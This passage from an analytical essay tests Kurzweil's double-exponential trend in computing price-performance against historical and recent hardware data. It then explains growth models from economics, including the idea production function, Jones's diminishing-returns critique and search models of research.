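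*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) strengthens the feedback by supposing that the researchers are software running on the chips they design. Moore's law then depends on the time the researchers experience. If they need 18 months of work to double the speed of chips, the first doubling takes 18 calendar months, the next takes 9, the one after takes 4.5, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. If their speed rises continuously instead of once per doubling, it becomes infinite after 26 months. The equation is dy/dt = e^y, where y is the time experienced. This is Moravec's equation again, but the exponential now comes from the historical record of chips, with no assumption about how innovations combine.

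Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and used it to distinguish strong feedback from weak. In his view, giving Intel's human engineers computers from ten years in the future might cut the doubling time from 18 months to 17, whereas researchers running as software would work 64 times as fast on chips from six doublings ahead. A commenter objected that engineers can't design modern chips without modern computers to simulate them. Yudkowsky answered that clusters of old machines would probably do, but neither had measurements from a chip company.

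Yudkowsky recalls putting a similar question to Kurzweil in person. He asked why Kurzweil's chart continued Moore's law unchanged past the point where computers were a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going, and seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at improving them. The two effects could cancel out, but Kurzweil's answer doesn't explain why they should match so exactly. Yudkowsky expected faster engineers to speed up Moore's law.

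### What a singularity can mean in a finite world

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid as the date approaches. He still expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. In the model with R = 0.1, the community takes over five years to double for the first time, but grows from a hundred times its original size to infinity in six weeks. Nobody could build the machines that fast, so the forecast fails in its last six weeks, though it might still be roughly right for the preceding years.

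Sandberg compares such infinities with the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark where those theories stop applying. He also quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who go further and interpret a singularity as the sign of an abrupt change of regime. The mathematics alone doesn't show that the change would be abrupt, because growth could leave the hyperbola gradually and well before the critical date.

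Physical limits can remove the singularity. Jafari and colleagues translate limits on power, memory and data transmission into ceilings on the speed of improvement. If f(x) can't exceed some constant, Osgood's integral is infinite and growth is at most linear. But the ceiling may be very high, so knowledge could still increase enormously before the ceiling slows its growth.

Ord focuses on the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. Suppose that, in Yudkowsky's example, making a new generation of chips always takes at least one calendar month. The doublings then take 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 and 1.125 months, and one month each after that. At month 36, when the original equation reaches infinity, chips are 64 times as fast as at the start. From then on, growth is only exponential, at a factor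 of 4,096 a year.

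## Whether the price of computing has followed a double exponential

No one can check whether growth reaches infinity, but Kurzweil's double exponential also gives values for ordinary dates. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, and the curve fitted to twentieth-century machines is

log10 S = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00.

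The formula gives log10 S = −5 in 1900, or one calculation every 28 hours, and 9.4 in 2000, or about 2.5 billion calculations a second. The first term grows 3.4-fold per century, so the growth rate of S rises by only about 1.2% a year and takes 57 years to double. The doubling time of S falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. It drops below one year in 2015 and reaches ten and a half months in 2026.

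Kurzweil used the curve to predict that a human brain's worth of computing, which he put at 10^16 calculations per second, would cost $1,000 in about 2023 and one cent in about 2037. He predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second by about 2049, as much as ten billion brains. The curve gives about 1.1 × 10^17 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2026.

### What $1,000 buys

The best current data come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the price and sales of 24 kinds of AI chip. It measures performance in bit-operations per second, which is the number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. One operation on 16-bit numbers therefore counts the same as two on 8-bit numbers. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought an average of 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, so $1,000 bought the equivalent of about 1.8 × 10^14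 operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

The blog post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) defends Kurzweil's trend with a cheaper product, a $270 AMD graphics card. The table compares these products with the value Kurzweil's formula gives for the same date.

| Hardware | Number format | Operations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
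| AMD RX 7600, 2023, $270 | 32-bit | 8.0 × 10^13 | 135-fold |
| Nvidia H100, 2025, $26,000 | 8-bit | 7.5 × 10^13 | 670-fold |
| Average AI chip, end of 2025 | 8-bit equivalent | 1.8 × 10^14 | 630-fold |
| Average AI chip, end of 2025 | 16-bit equivalent | 8.8 × 10^13 | 1,260-fold |
| Google TPU v6e, end of 2025 | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^14 | 250-fold |

Even these figures understate the cost of the hardware, because Epoch AI's prices leave out the server around the chip, and its price for Google's chip is what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Inflation since 2005 would account for less than a factor of two.

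The post adds the AMD card to Kurzweil's plot and concludes that it is still on trend. But the curve climbs 21 powers of ten between 1900 and 2023, so a gap of two powers of ten is easy to miss on the chart.

The gap is also widening. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which means it doubled every 1.7 years. Kurzweil's curve requires growth of about 120% a year. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, but the curve rises about 800-fold over the same period. If the 1.7-year doubling time holds, $1,000 will buy 10^16 8-bit operations per second in about 2035, twelve years later than Kurzweil predicted.

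Three years is a short record, though, and growth within it was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The second half alone would give a doubling time close to Kurzweil's.

### Whether low-precision operations count

An 8-bit number can take 256 values, and a 32-bit number more than four billion. Arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits needs less circuitry and memory, so a chip can do more of it per second. Neural networks tolerate the larger rounding errors, but many scientific simulations don't. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data, that specialised 16-bit units run about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit ones.

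*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measures performance separately for each number format from the mid-2000s to 2025. Performance per chip doubled every 1.43 years at 16 bits and every 1.67 years at 32 bits. At 64 bits, which much scientific work needs, doubling took between 2.05 and 3.79 years. Release prices also doubled about every five years, which implies that performance per dollar doubled roughly every 2 years at 16 bits and every 2.5 years at 32 bits.

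"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, gives a much faster rate, with chip performance doubling about every 1.08 years. That is not far from Kurzweil's curve. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this rate comes from comparing older chips at 16 bits with newer ones at 4 bits, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Shorter numbers do benefit anyone running a neural network, but the switch to them can't go on for long, because 4 bits can be halved only twice before reaching 1.

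So the choice of precision can make recent growth look close to Kurzweil's rate or far below it. But even if every bit-operation counted as a full calculation, the average AI chip at the end of 2025 would reach only about 1/80 of the level he predicted.

### Two centuries of machines

The most thorough study of the longer record is *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the economist William Nordhaus. He collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from clerks with pencils to the computers of 2006. No single test suits all of them, so he chained several together: addition time for the early machines, then formulas that included memory and word size, then modern benchmark programs. As a check, a colleague timed a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. The computer was 4.7 × 10^11 times as powerful as a person by this direct test, compared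 with 4.1 × 10^11 in the chained index.

Nordhaus then estimated a separate growth rate for each decade after 1945. In the statistical test for a single break in the trend, 1944 fit best, although neighbouring years fit almost as well.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, used a similar method for chips sold up to 2022. On a benchmark that runs many integer tasks at once, the performance per dollar of ordinary computers' central processors doubled every 1.2 years from 2000 to 2005. The doubling time then lengthened to 2.8 years, and to 5.9 years after 2015. Graphics chips improved faster, but their improvement also slowed. The table converts the published growth rates into doubling times.

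| Period | Measured doubling time (years) | Kurzweil's curve (years) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | no clear improvement | 4.1 in 1900, 2.4 in 1945 | Nordhaus |
| 1945–55 | 1.5 | 2.2 | Nordhaus |
| 1955–65 | 1.6 | 2.0 | Nordhaus |
| 1965–75 | 1.9 | 1.7 | Nordhaus |
| 1975–85 | 3.2 | 1.5 | Nordhaus |
| 1985–95 | 0.9 | 1.4 | Nordhaus |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Nordhaus |
| 2006–15, graphics chips | 2.1 | 1.1 | Coyle and Hampton |
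| 2015–22, graphics chips | 3.7 | 1.0 | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2023–25, AI chips | 1.7 | 0.9 | Epoch AI |

A double exponential requires the doubling time to shrink steadily, but the measured doubling time does not. Progress accelerated during the Second World War, slowed for three decades, accelerated again in the mid-1980s and slowed after 2005. Some of these changes are within the margin of error, but the accelerations around 1945 and 1985 are highly significant. The last three rows mix different measures. Coyle and Hampton count only 32-bit operations on graphics chips, so they miss the gains from using shorter numbers. Epoch AI includes those gains, which could explain part of the apparent recovery after 2022.

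Kurzweil's reading was reasonable when he published it. Between 1985 and 2006, computing per dollar doubled about once a year, faster than in any earlier period. His curve passes close to those rates but does not fit the later data.

### How a few straight lines imitate a double exponential

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, ran the main statistical comparison of growth laws. They used six series, measuring storage, bandwidth and calculation speed each with and without cost. Five of the series reach back to the nineteenth century. Their first model amounts to estimating the exponent p in dx/dt = k x^p, with an allowance for the tendency of a machine that beats the trend to have neighbours that also beat it. The estimate of p was significantly above 1 in all six series, which rules out a single exponential and implies a finite-time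 singularity, but at a date too uncertain to be useful.

Nagy and colleagues then fitted two alternatives, Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a date that the fitting procedure chose. They ranked the curves with a score that penalises extra parameters. The pair of exponentials beat the hyperbola in five series out of six, and the double exponential lost to the hyperbola in four. The differences were small, and they concluded that they could reject steady exponential growth but could not choose between the other three curves. Their data came from a collection published in 2006, so the data include almost none of the later slowdown.

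The curves were hard to separate because two plain exponentials can stay close to Kurzweil's curve for 1900 to 2000. If one doubles every 2.8 years until mid-1957 and the other doubles every 1.55 years after that, they stay within a factor of 1.9 of his curve for the whole century, during which S rises 250-trillion-fold. Adding a second change of slope reduces the largest error to about 31%.

Extended to the start of 2026, the later of the two exponentials gives about 1.6 × 10^14 calculations per second for $1,000, which is 700 times less than Kurzweil's curve and very close to the 8-bit figure for the average AI chip. That match is partly luck, since counting at 16 or 32 bits would spoil it. Even so, two exponentials drawn in 2000 would have forecast 2026 far better than the double exponential.

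### Choosing the milestones

Kurzweil's curve rises about 25,000-fold between 1900 and 1945, a period in which Nordhaus finds no clear improvement. Much of the upward bend in the double exponential therefore depends on which early machines are included. Kurzweil's earliest were the 1890 census tabulators, which, according to Nordhaus, could only count people in categories, not subtract or multiply. Measuring from a weak and expensive machine makes progress in the early decades look rapid, when it would look flat measured from a clerk with a pencil.

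A chart's starting date matters as much. If the main break came in about 1944, a chart that begins just before then will show little of the early bend. Kurzweil's 2024 chart, which shows a straight line, begins in 1939.

The choice of recent machines also affects the fit. *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), the investor Steve Jurvetson's latest version of Kurzweil's chart, shows only the best machine of each period and omits thousands of others, including everything Intel made in the previous fifteen years. The line passes from central processors to graphics chips and then to AI chips, with Nvidia's H100 plotted at its 8-bit speed, and the last dot is a prediction for 2026. Plotting only the best machines is a legitimate way to track the frontier, and Nagy and colleagues do the same. But because the chart switches between kinds of chip and kinds of arithmetic, it doesn't measure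 the price of the same kind of computing throughout.

Jurvetson's justification is that technologies replace each other. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) describes each technology as following an S-curve of slow early progress, a steep rise and a plateau, and the long trend as many S-curves joined together. The 2023 blog post therefore dismisses doubling times of two years or more as describing only the flattening stage of graphics chips.

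The argument has some support, because specialised AI circuits did bring a large jump. But joining S-curves produces a double exponential only if each new technology improves faster than the last by the right amount, and S-curves don't guarantee that. The argument also makes the law hard to refute, since any slowdown can count as the top of one more S-curve. By the end of 2025 the successor chips were on sale and included in Epoch AI's average, yet the shortfall had grown. A former chip designer who replied to the post compared how long successive hundredfold gains in performance per dollar took across several kinds of hardware. The gain up to 2003 took six years, the next nine and the one after that eleven.

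Jurvetson has also warned, in a remark that Nagy and colleagues quote, that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". Because this applies to anyone who divides the record into straight lines by eye, Nagy and colleagues used the fitting procedure to locate the break. Nordhaus fixed his decade boundaries in advance, and Coyle and Hampton picked 2005 because an important source of faster chips had run out by then.

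### Computing per dollar and computing in total

Total computing has grown far faster than computing per dollar because spending has also risen sharply. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips, adjusted for inflation, rose from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold and spending 16-fold, so buyers got 40 times as much computing per quarter. That total doubled about every six months, and higher spending accounted for 75% of the doublings.

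In AI research, too, computing capacity has grown faster than performance per dollar. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that the hardware capacity used to develop new AI methods grew 2.14-fold a year, while performance per dollar grew about 1.3-fold. A chart of total computing could therefore seem to confirm or even exceed Kurzweil's curve, although the curve is about price.

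High spending can also push prices up. Nvidia announced its RTX 5090 graphics card at $1,999 in January 2025. By September 2026 the card cost about $5,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*, which attributes the increase to demand from AI. The card's performance per dollar fell by 60% in those twenty months, while Kurzweil's curve rises nearly fourfold. Other graphics cards also became more expensive. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest cards in stock in ten countries, reported a 35% rise in three months.

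Falling costs and rising output are hard to separate in the historical record. Under Wright's law, the main alternative to Moore's law, a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that the two laws forecast almost equally well, because they predict the same path for costs when output grows exponentially.

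The AI boom breaks that regularity, which allows a rough test of Kurzweil's resources model, in which a 16-fold rise in spending should make the growth rate 16 times as high. Epoch AI measures growth of 49% a year, compared with the earlier 30%, but the two figures are based on different measures and the difference is far less than 16-fold. New chips take years to design, and AI chips are only part of all computing, so some of the response may be still to come, but it would have to be enormous for the model to hold.

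## The economists' idea production function and diminishing returns

The mismatch between spending and progress in AI chips has a precedent in data on the whole economy, which economists were debating thirty years earlier. Their debate concerned an equation that contains Kurzweil's resources model as a special case:

dA/dt = d L^λ A^φ.

This is the idea production function. It gives the amount of new knowledge per unit of time, dA/dt, that research input L produces when the existing stock of knowledge is A. The d on the right is a positive constant, and the exponents λ (lambda) and φ (phi) determine what kind of growth follows. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

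g = d L^λ / A^(1−φ).

### What the exponents measure

The exponent φ measures the net result of two opposite effects of existing knowledge, which Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, calls standing on shoulders and fishing out. Standing on shoulders speeds up research, as when a programmer downloads other people's code and finishes in an afternoon what once took months. Fishing out slows it, because researchers may find the obvious ideas first, just as each catch from a pond stocked with only 100 fish can make the next one harder. φ is above 0 if the first effect is stronger, so that a researcher discovers more per year as knowledge accumulates, and below 0 if the second is stronger.

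Even with φ above 0, percentage improvements can become harder to find. In the earlier example with A^(1/2) and constant research input, the growth rate halved when A quadrupled. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) therefore writes the equation with β = 1 − φ, which measures how quickly percentage improvements become harder to find.

The other exponent, λ, measures how much the rate of discovery rises when more people do research at the same time. Researchers can duplicate each other's work, as when two laboratories race to develop the same drug and produce only one drug between them. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery, but if λ is 1/2, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers.

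### One design, many factories

L in this equation is the total research input. Because ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else, L is not divided by the number of people who will use the results. A million office workers need a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that was written once.

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, illustrates how this affects production. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year in a factory with 100 workers. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no second design. If it also doubled the engineering time and got a 30-megabyte drive, it would produce three times as much storage from twice as much of every input. Unlike the design, a skill such as the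 ability to add belongs to one person, and teaching it to a second person costs as much as teaching it to the first.

Because ideas are nonrival, every researcher in Romer's model can use the whole stock A at once. A patent holder can stop competitors from selling the patented product, but not from reading the patent and learning something that helps them design a different one. Income per person also depends on the total stock of ideas, so a larger population can make each of its members richer by making more discoveries.

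### Romer's equation with a rising number of researchers

Romer's equation for research is dA/dt = δ H A, where H is the human capital in research (roughly, people weighted by their education and training) and δ is a constant. This is the idea production function with λ and φ both equal to 1. The growth rate of A is δH, so it is proportional to the human capital in research.

Romer held the total stock of human capital constant, largely to simplify the mathematics, and got steady exponential growth. Kurzweil's resources model, dW/dt = c1 c2 N W, is Romer's equation with an input that grows exponentially. Before Kurzweil published it, Jones had pointed out in *Growth* (1998) that a growing population makes the growth rate of income per person in Romer's model rise exponentially. Jones considered this a defect of the model, whereas Kurzweil presented the same behaviour as a law of technology.

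Romer acknowledged how much his model depended on φ. He wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result" of the model, and that growth would slow down if A entered the research equation less than proportionally. He considered it an empirical question whether research opportunities were petering out, and he saw no evidence in recent history that they were.

### Jones's objection

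In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, compared the number of scientists and engineers in research with the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that additional labour and capital don't explain. In the United States, the number of researchers rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan, it rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Productivity growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan.

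If λ and φ both equal 1, a fivefold rise in research should have raised growth from 2% a year to 10%. But income per person in the United States grew at close to 1.8% a year from 1870 onwards. Jones found that a trend line fitted to the years 1870 to 1929 predicted income in the 1990s quite well.

Jones noted that research rose in all the countries he examined, so his result stays the same if their researchers are added together to account for ideas crossing borders. In his later count, the number of researchers in five large economies (France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993.

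Duplicated effort doesn't make φ = 1 plausible either, unless the duplication is extreme. λ would have to be below 0.06 for a fivefold rise in researchers to raise the growth rate by less than a tenth. Doubling the number of researchers would then yield only about 4% more discoveries.

Patents provide a check that does not depend on measured productivity. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, found that the number of patents granted each year to American inventors had stayed roughly flat over three decades while research employment rose sharply. He cites surveys of research managers that don't support the alternative explanation that firms had become less inclined to patent their inventions.

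### Steady growth with phi below 1

Jones's alternative keeps Romer's account of why firms do research but lets φ be below 1. Suppose that research input grows at a constant rate n. In the formula g = d L^λ / A^(1−φ), the numerator then grows at the rate λn and the denominator at the rate (1 − φ)g. The growth rate g can stay constant only if the two are equal, which gives

g = λn/(1 − φ).

The growth rate g moves towards this steady rate from any starting point, because g changes at a proportional rate of λn − (1 − φ)g per year, which is positive when g is below the steady rate and negative when g is above it.

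The table applies this to the earlier example, in which knowledge initially grows at 10% a year and research input grows at 5% a year, with λ equal to 1.

| φ | A after 40 years (starting at 1) | Growth rate in year 40 | Eventual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5.2 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 13.8 | 5.4% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9 | about 3,800 | 32% | 50% |
| 0.95 | about 19,500 | 45% | 100% |
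| 1 | about 354,000 | 74% | rises without limit |

With φ at 0.5, the steady growth rate is 0.05/0.5, or 10%, which is also the initial rate, so A keeps growing at that rate. With φ at 1, the same starting point and inputs produce about 6,500 times as much knowledge as with φ at 0.5.

Jones writes in *Growth and Ideas* that the evidence does not necessarily rule out a φ of 0.95. That seems too generous, at least if λ is near 1. With φ at 0.95, the fivefold rise in American researchers would have raised growth from 2% to about 9%, close to the 10% that φ = 1 implies. The post-war record therefore counts against a range of values near 1, and Jones later put φ at about −2 for the American economy.

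Economists call such models semi-endogenous. They attribute growth to research that firms choose to do, but the long-run growth rate depends on factors the models take as given, such as population growth. If research input stops growing, the growth rate of knowledge gradually falls toward zero. In the φ = 0.5 example with constant input, A reaches only 9 after forty years, and its growth rate has dropped to 3.3%. William Nordhaus had already linked long-run growth in income per person to population growth in 1969, and called this link a "peculiar result".

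Jones emphasised in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that, given this result, a research subsidy does not permanently raise the growth rate. In Romer's model, by contrast, a subsidy that permanently doubles the amount of research permanently doubles the growth rate. With φ at 0.5, the same subsidy raises growth from 10% to 20%, but growth then drifts back to 10%. The stock of knowledge ends up four times as large as it would have been without the subsidy.

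But the drift can take a long time. If research input grows at 5% a year, growth is still 13.3% fourteen years after the subsidy. If it grows at 1% a year, a comparable drift takes 69 years. A government that cares about the next half-century might therefore get most of what it wanted from a "temporary" effect on growth.

Economists call the ratio λ/(1 − φ), or λ/β, the returns to research, r. The steady growth rate is r times n, and a permanent doubling of research input eventually adds r doublings to the knowledge stock. In the subsidy example r is 2, so knowledge quadruples. We can infer only this ratio from steady growth, not λ and φ separately, because a λ of 1 with a φ of 0.5 gives the same steady rate as a λ of 0.5 with a φ of 0.75.

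### Spreading research over more products

Several economists accepted Jones's evidence but wanted to keep the conclusion that policy can change growth permanently. *Growth without Scale Effects* (Young, 1998) and other papers proposed that a larger economy also makes more kinds of product. Suppose 200,000 researchers work on 1,000 products, 200 to each. If the economy later has a million researchers and 5,000 products, each product still has 200 people improving it, so growth stays the same even if φ is 1 within every product line. Economists call these models fully endogenous because growth can continue without a growing population and a permanent research subsidy still raises the growth rate permanently.

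Jones objects that the number of products has to grow exactly in proportion to the population. If it grows more slowly, the number of researchers per product increases and growth accelerates, as in Romer's model. If it grows faster, the number of researchers per product falls and improvement within each line eventually stops. φ must also be exactly 1 within each product line.

This objection is stronger for the distant future than for the existing record. If the number of products rises with the 0.9 power of the number of researchers, a fivefold increase in researchers raises the number of researchers per product by only 17%, which would take a growth rate of 2% to about 2.35%. Noisy data might not reveal such a change over forty years, so the product models could fit the record even if the number of products doesn't rise exactly in proportion to the number of researchers.

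A harder problem for them is that the *share* of people doing research has also risen. According to Jones (2002), it tripled in the United States between 1950 and 1993, to more than 0.75% of workers. If the number of products keeps pace with the population, tripling the share triples the number of researchers per product, so each product should have come to improve three times as fast. Defenders can point out that research spending rose much less as a share of national income, and mostly before 1960, but that figure includes defence and space research, and the upward trend reappears when Jones leaves these out.

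The direct test is to compare research effort with progress within single product lines. Jones reports that progress in computer chips, among other cases, has required more and more research, so β appears to be above zero there too.

Jones estimates that population growth, the sole source of long-run growth in the formula λn/(1 − φ), has produced only about 20% of American growth in income per person since 1950. Most of the rest came from more years of education and a rising share of people doing research. Neither can rise forever, so growth has been well above the rate that population growth alone would support. It looked steady because these temporary sources increased smoothly, which is also a coincidence, though a milder one than the number of products growing exactly in proportion to population.

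Jones concludes that growth could slow markedly when the temporary sources run out, but he doesn't know when that will be. The research share is still tiny. If it kept tripling every 43 years, it would take almost two centuries from 1993 to reach 100%. China and India could also add many researchers.

### When knowledge raises research input

So far n has come from outside the equation. Now suppose that research input depends on knowledge itself, so that L = c A^η, where c is a constant and η (eta) is the percentage by which research input rises when knowledge rises by 1%. Substituting this into the idea production function gives

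dA/dt = d (c A^η)^λ A^φ = d c^λ A^(φ+λη).

The total feedback exponent is therefore p = φ + λη. The φ term is the direct effect of existing knowledge, which can help or hinder researchers, and λη is its indirect effect through increasing their number or equipment. The next table combines this case with the earlier ones, assuming λ, n and η are positive.

| Research input L | φ below 1 | φ equal to 1 | φ above 1 |
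|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | growth rate falls towards zero | exponential | infinite at a finite date |
| Grows at rate n | growth rate settles at λn/(1 − φ) | double-exponential | infinite at a finite date |
| Proportional to A^η | slower than exponential if φ + λη is below 1; exponential if it equals 1; infinite at a finite date if it is above 1 | infinite at a finite date | infinite at a finite date |

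The bottom left cell matters most for Jones's argument. Evidence that φ is below 1 rules out an explosion only if research input responds weakly enough to knowledge. With φ at 0.5, λ at 1 and initial growth of 10%, an η of 0.25 makes the growth rate fall over time, and A reaches 16 after forty years. An η of 0.5 exactly offsets the diminishing returns, so A grows at a steady 10% and reaches 55 in the same time. With η at 0.75, A becomes infinite in year 40, and with η at 1 it does so in year 20.

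Blow-up requires λη to exceed 1 − φ, or equivalently rη to exceed 1. For every 1% rise in knowledge, research input has to rise by more than 0.5% if r is 2, and by more than 2% if r is 1/2.

The size of η depends on what research uses. If a fixed share of national output is spent on laboratory equipment, research input rises as ideas make the economy more productive. Jones mentions this "lab equipment" version as an alternative to his own model, in which only people do research. If research needs people and their number doesn't respond to technology, more money may just raise their wages, leaving η close to zero. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar condition for an economy with many research sectors: growth explodes if the technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

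Even weak feedback raises the growth rate when research input is also growing for outside reasons. If L is proportional to A^η and also grows independently at the rate n, the steady growth rate becomes λn/(1 − φ − λη). With φ at 0.5, λ at 1 and n at 5%, growth settles at 10% if η is 0, at 20% if η is 0.25 and at 50% if η is 0.4. If η is 0.5, the denominator is zero and growth is double-exponential. Higher values of η make A infinite at a finite date. Within this family of equations, Kurzweil's law is therefore the boundary between steady growth and a singularity.

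Robert Solow, whose 1956 model most later growth theory builds on, thought it unreasonable to rely on an exponent of exactly 1. His paper *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994) discusses capital instead of knowledge, but the mathematics is the same. Suppose output rises with the 1.05 power of capital and a tenth of output goes into new capital. A 20% increase in capital then raises output by about 21%, which economists might be unable to distinguish from the 20% that strict proportionality would give. Output still becomes infinite in about 200 years.

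Jones replies that any model of permanently steady growth needs an exponent of 1 somewhere, and that population is the least objectionable place to put it. Twice as many people with the same birth and death rates have twice as many children, but there is no comparable reason for twice as much knowledge to produce exactly twice as much new knowledge. This is a good argument for proportionality at given birth and death rates, but the rates can change, as Jones acknowledges, so even his model doesn't guarantee steady growth.

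There is also little reason to expect φ to stay the same as knowledge accumulates. Jones calls the equation elegant but says economists have little reason to believe it is correct. A single discovery can open up a field and make its researchers far more productive for a while, as he suggested the decoding of the human genome might do. In other fields progress stalls for a long time, as with the journey from New York to San Francisco, which he noted had stopped getting faster. A φ estimated from twentieth-century data could therefore be too high or too low for future research.

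## Why ideas get harder to find: search models

In the idea production function, a β above zero means that percentage improvements get harder to find, without explaining why. One explanation treats research as a search in which researchers draw techniques at random from a pool, test them and keep the best. The first few draws can easily beat the current best, but after a thousand draws the best is already so good that the next draw will almost certainly fall short of it.

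### Sugarcane and the exhausted pool

The idea came partly from plant breeding. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) describes a research station in Barbados that bred sugarcane from random crossings. It released ten important commercial varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 its breeders began a second programme, crossing plants deliberately to strengthen particular traits, and by 1939 they had 14 important new varieties. The first five took about 1,800 seedlings each and the next nine about 2,700 each. Over the same decade, the old programme needed 13,000 seedlings per successful variety.

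In the model, a team runs a number of trials each year and adopts the best result if it beats the current crop yield. Trial yields follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of exceeding a given yield falls by a constant factor with each extra unit. If the average trial yields 1, one more trial raises the expected best yield by 0.0067 when the current yield is 5, but by only 0.000045 when it is 10. A trial costs the same in both cases, so research eventually stops being profitable and technology stagnates.

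In Evenson and Kislev's model, basic research prevents stagnation by moving the whole distribution of yields upward. If the distribution moves by a constant amount each year and the team keeps running the same number of trials, yields eventually rise by that amount each year. Running more trials narrows the gap between the crops in use and what basic research has made possible, but doesn't speed up long-run progress. Evenson and Kislev take the pace of basic research as given, so their model is better at explaining why a single line of research slows down than why progress as a whole continues.

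### The best of N draws

Let N be the number of draws so far, and let P(x) be the tail probability, the chance that a single draw exceeds x. On average, N P(x) draws exceed x. The record is usually near the level where this number equals 1, so we can estimate the record by solving N P(x) = 1 for x.

With a Pareto tail, the probability that a draw exceeds x is P(x) = x^(−θ) for x above 1, where θ (theta) is the tail index. A lower θ means a heavier tail, so extremely good ideas are more common. If θ is 2, one draw in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100. Solving N x^(−θ) = 1 for x gives a record of N^(1/θ) after N draws.

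With an exponential tail, P(x) = e^(−x), and the record is about ln N. Its exact average is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which exceeds ln N by about 0.58 when N is large.

The table also includes the normal distribution, or bell curve, and the lognormal, in which the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve.

| Draws | Normal | Exponential | Lognormal | Pareto, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
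| 1,000 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 22 | 32 |
| 1 million | 4.8 | 13.8 | 116 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 6.0 | 20.7 | 403 | 31,600 |

Each thousandfold increase in the number of draws multiplies the Pareto record by 32 but adds only 6.9 to the exponential record. If the number of draws grows exponentially, the Pareto record also grows exponentially, while the exponential record rises linearly, so its growth rate falls towards zero.

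### Flat patenting and the Pareto tail

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used a search model to explain why patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant while American research employment rose sixfold over four decades. In the 1994 version, Kortum cites data from 1952 to 1990 in which the number of patents that residents obtained at home also showed no trend in France, Germany or the United Kingdom, though it did in Japan.

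In the model, researchers get ideas at random for each of many products. An idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. After N ideas for a product, the latest is equally likely to have any rank from best to worst, so it is the best with probability 1/N. This is true for any continuous distribution of quality. After a million ideas, a product will have had only about 14 patents on average.

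The rate of patenting is therefore (dN/dt)/N, the growth rate of the number of ideas. The number of scientists and engineers in American industry grew 3.6% a year from 1957 to 1989. If each researcher has ideas at a fixed rate and this growth continues, N eventually grows 3.6% a year too, so the number of patents per year stays constant.

A constant number of patents per year produces steady percentage growth only if the average patent is always the same percentage improvement. The probability that a record-breaking idea at least doubles the record must then be the same whether the record is 10 or 10 million. If P(x) is the probability that an idea is better than x, then P(xy)/P(x) must equal P(y) for all x and y above 1. Only a power function does this, so the tail has to be Pareto. With a Pareto exponent θ of 2, a quarter of record-breaking ideas at least double the record, however high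 it is. With an exponential tail, the average record-breaking idea adds a fixed amount. If that amount is 1 unit, it is a 10% improvement on a record of 10 but only 0.1% on a record of 1,000.

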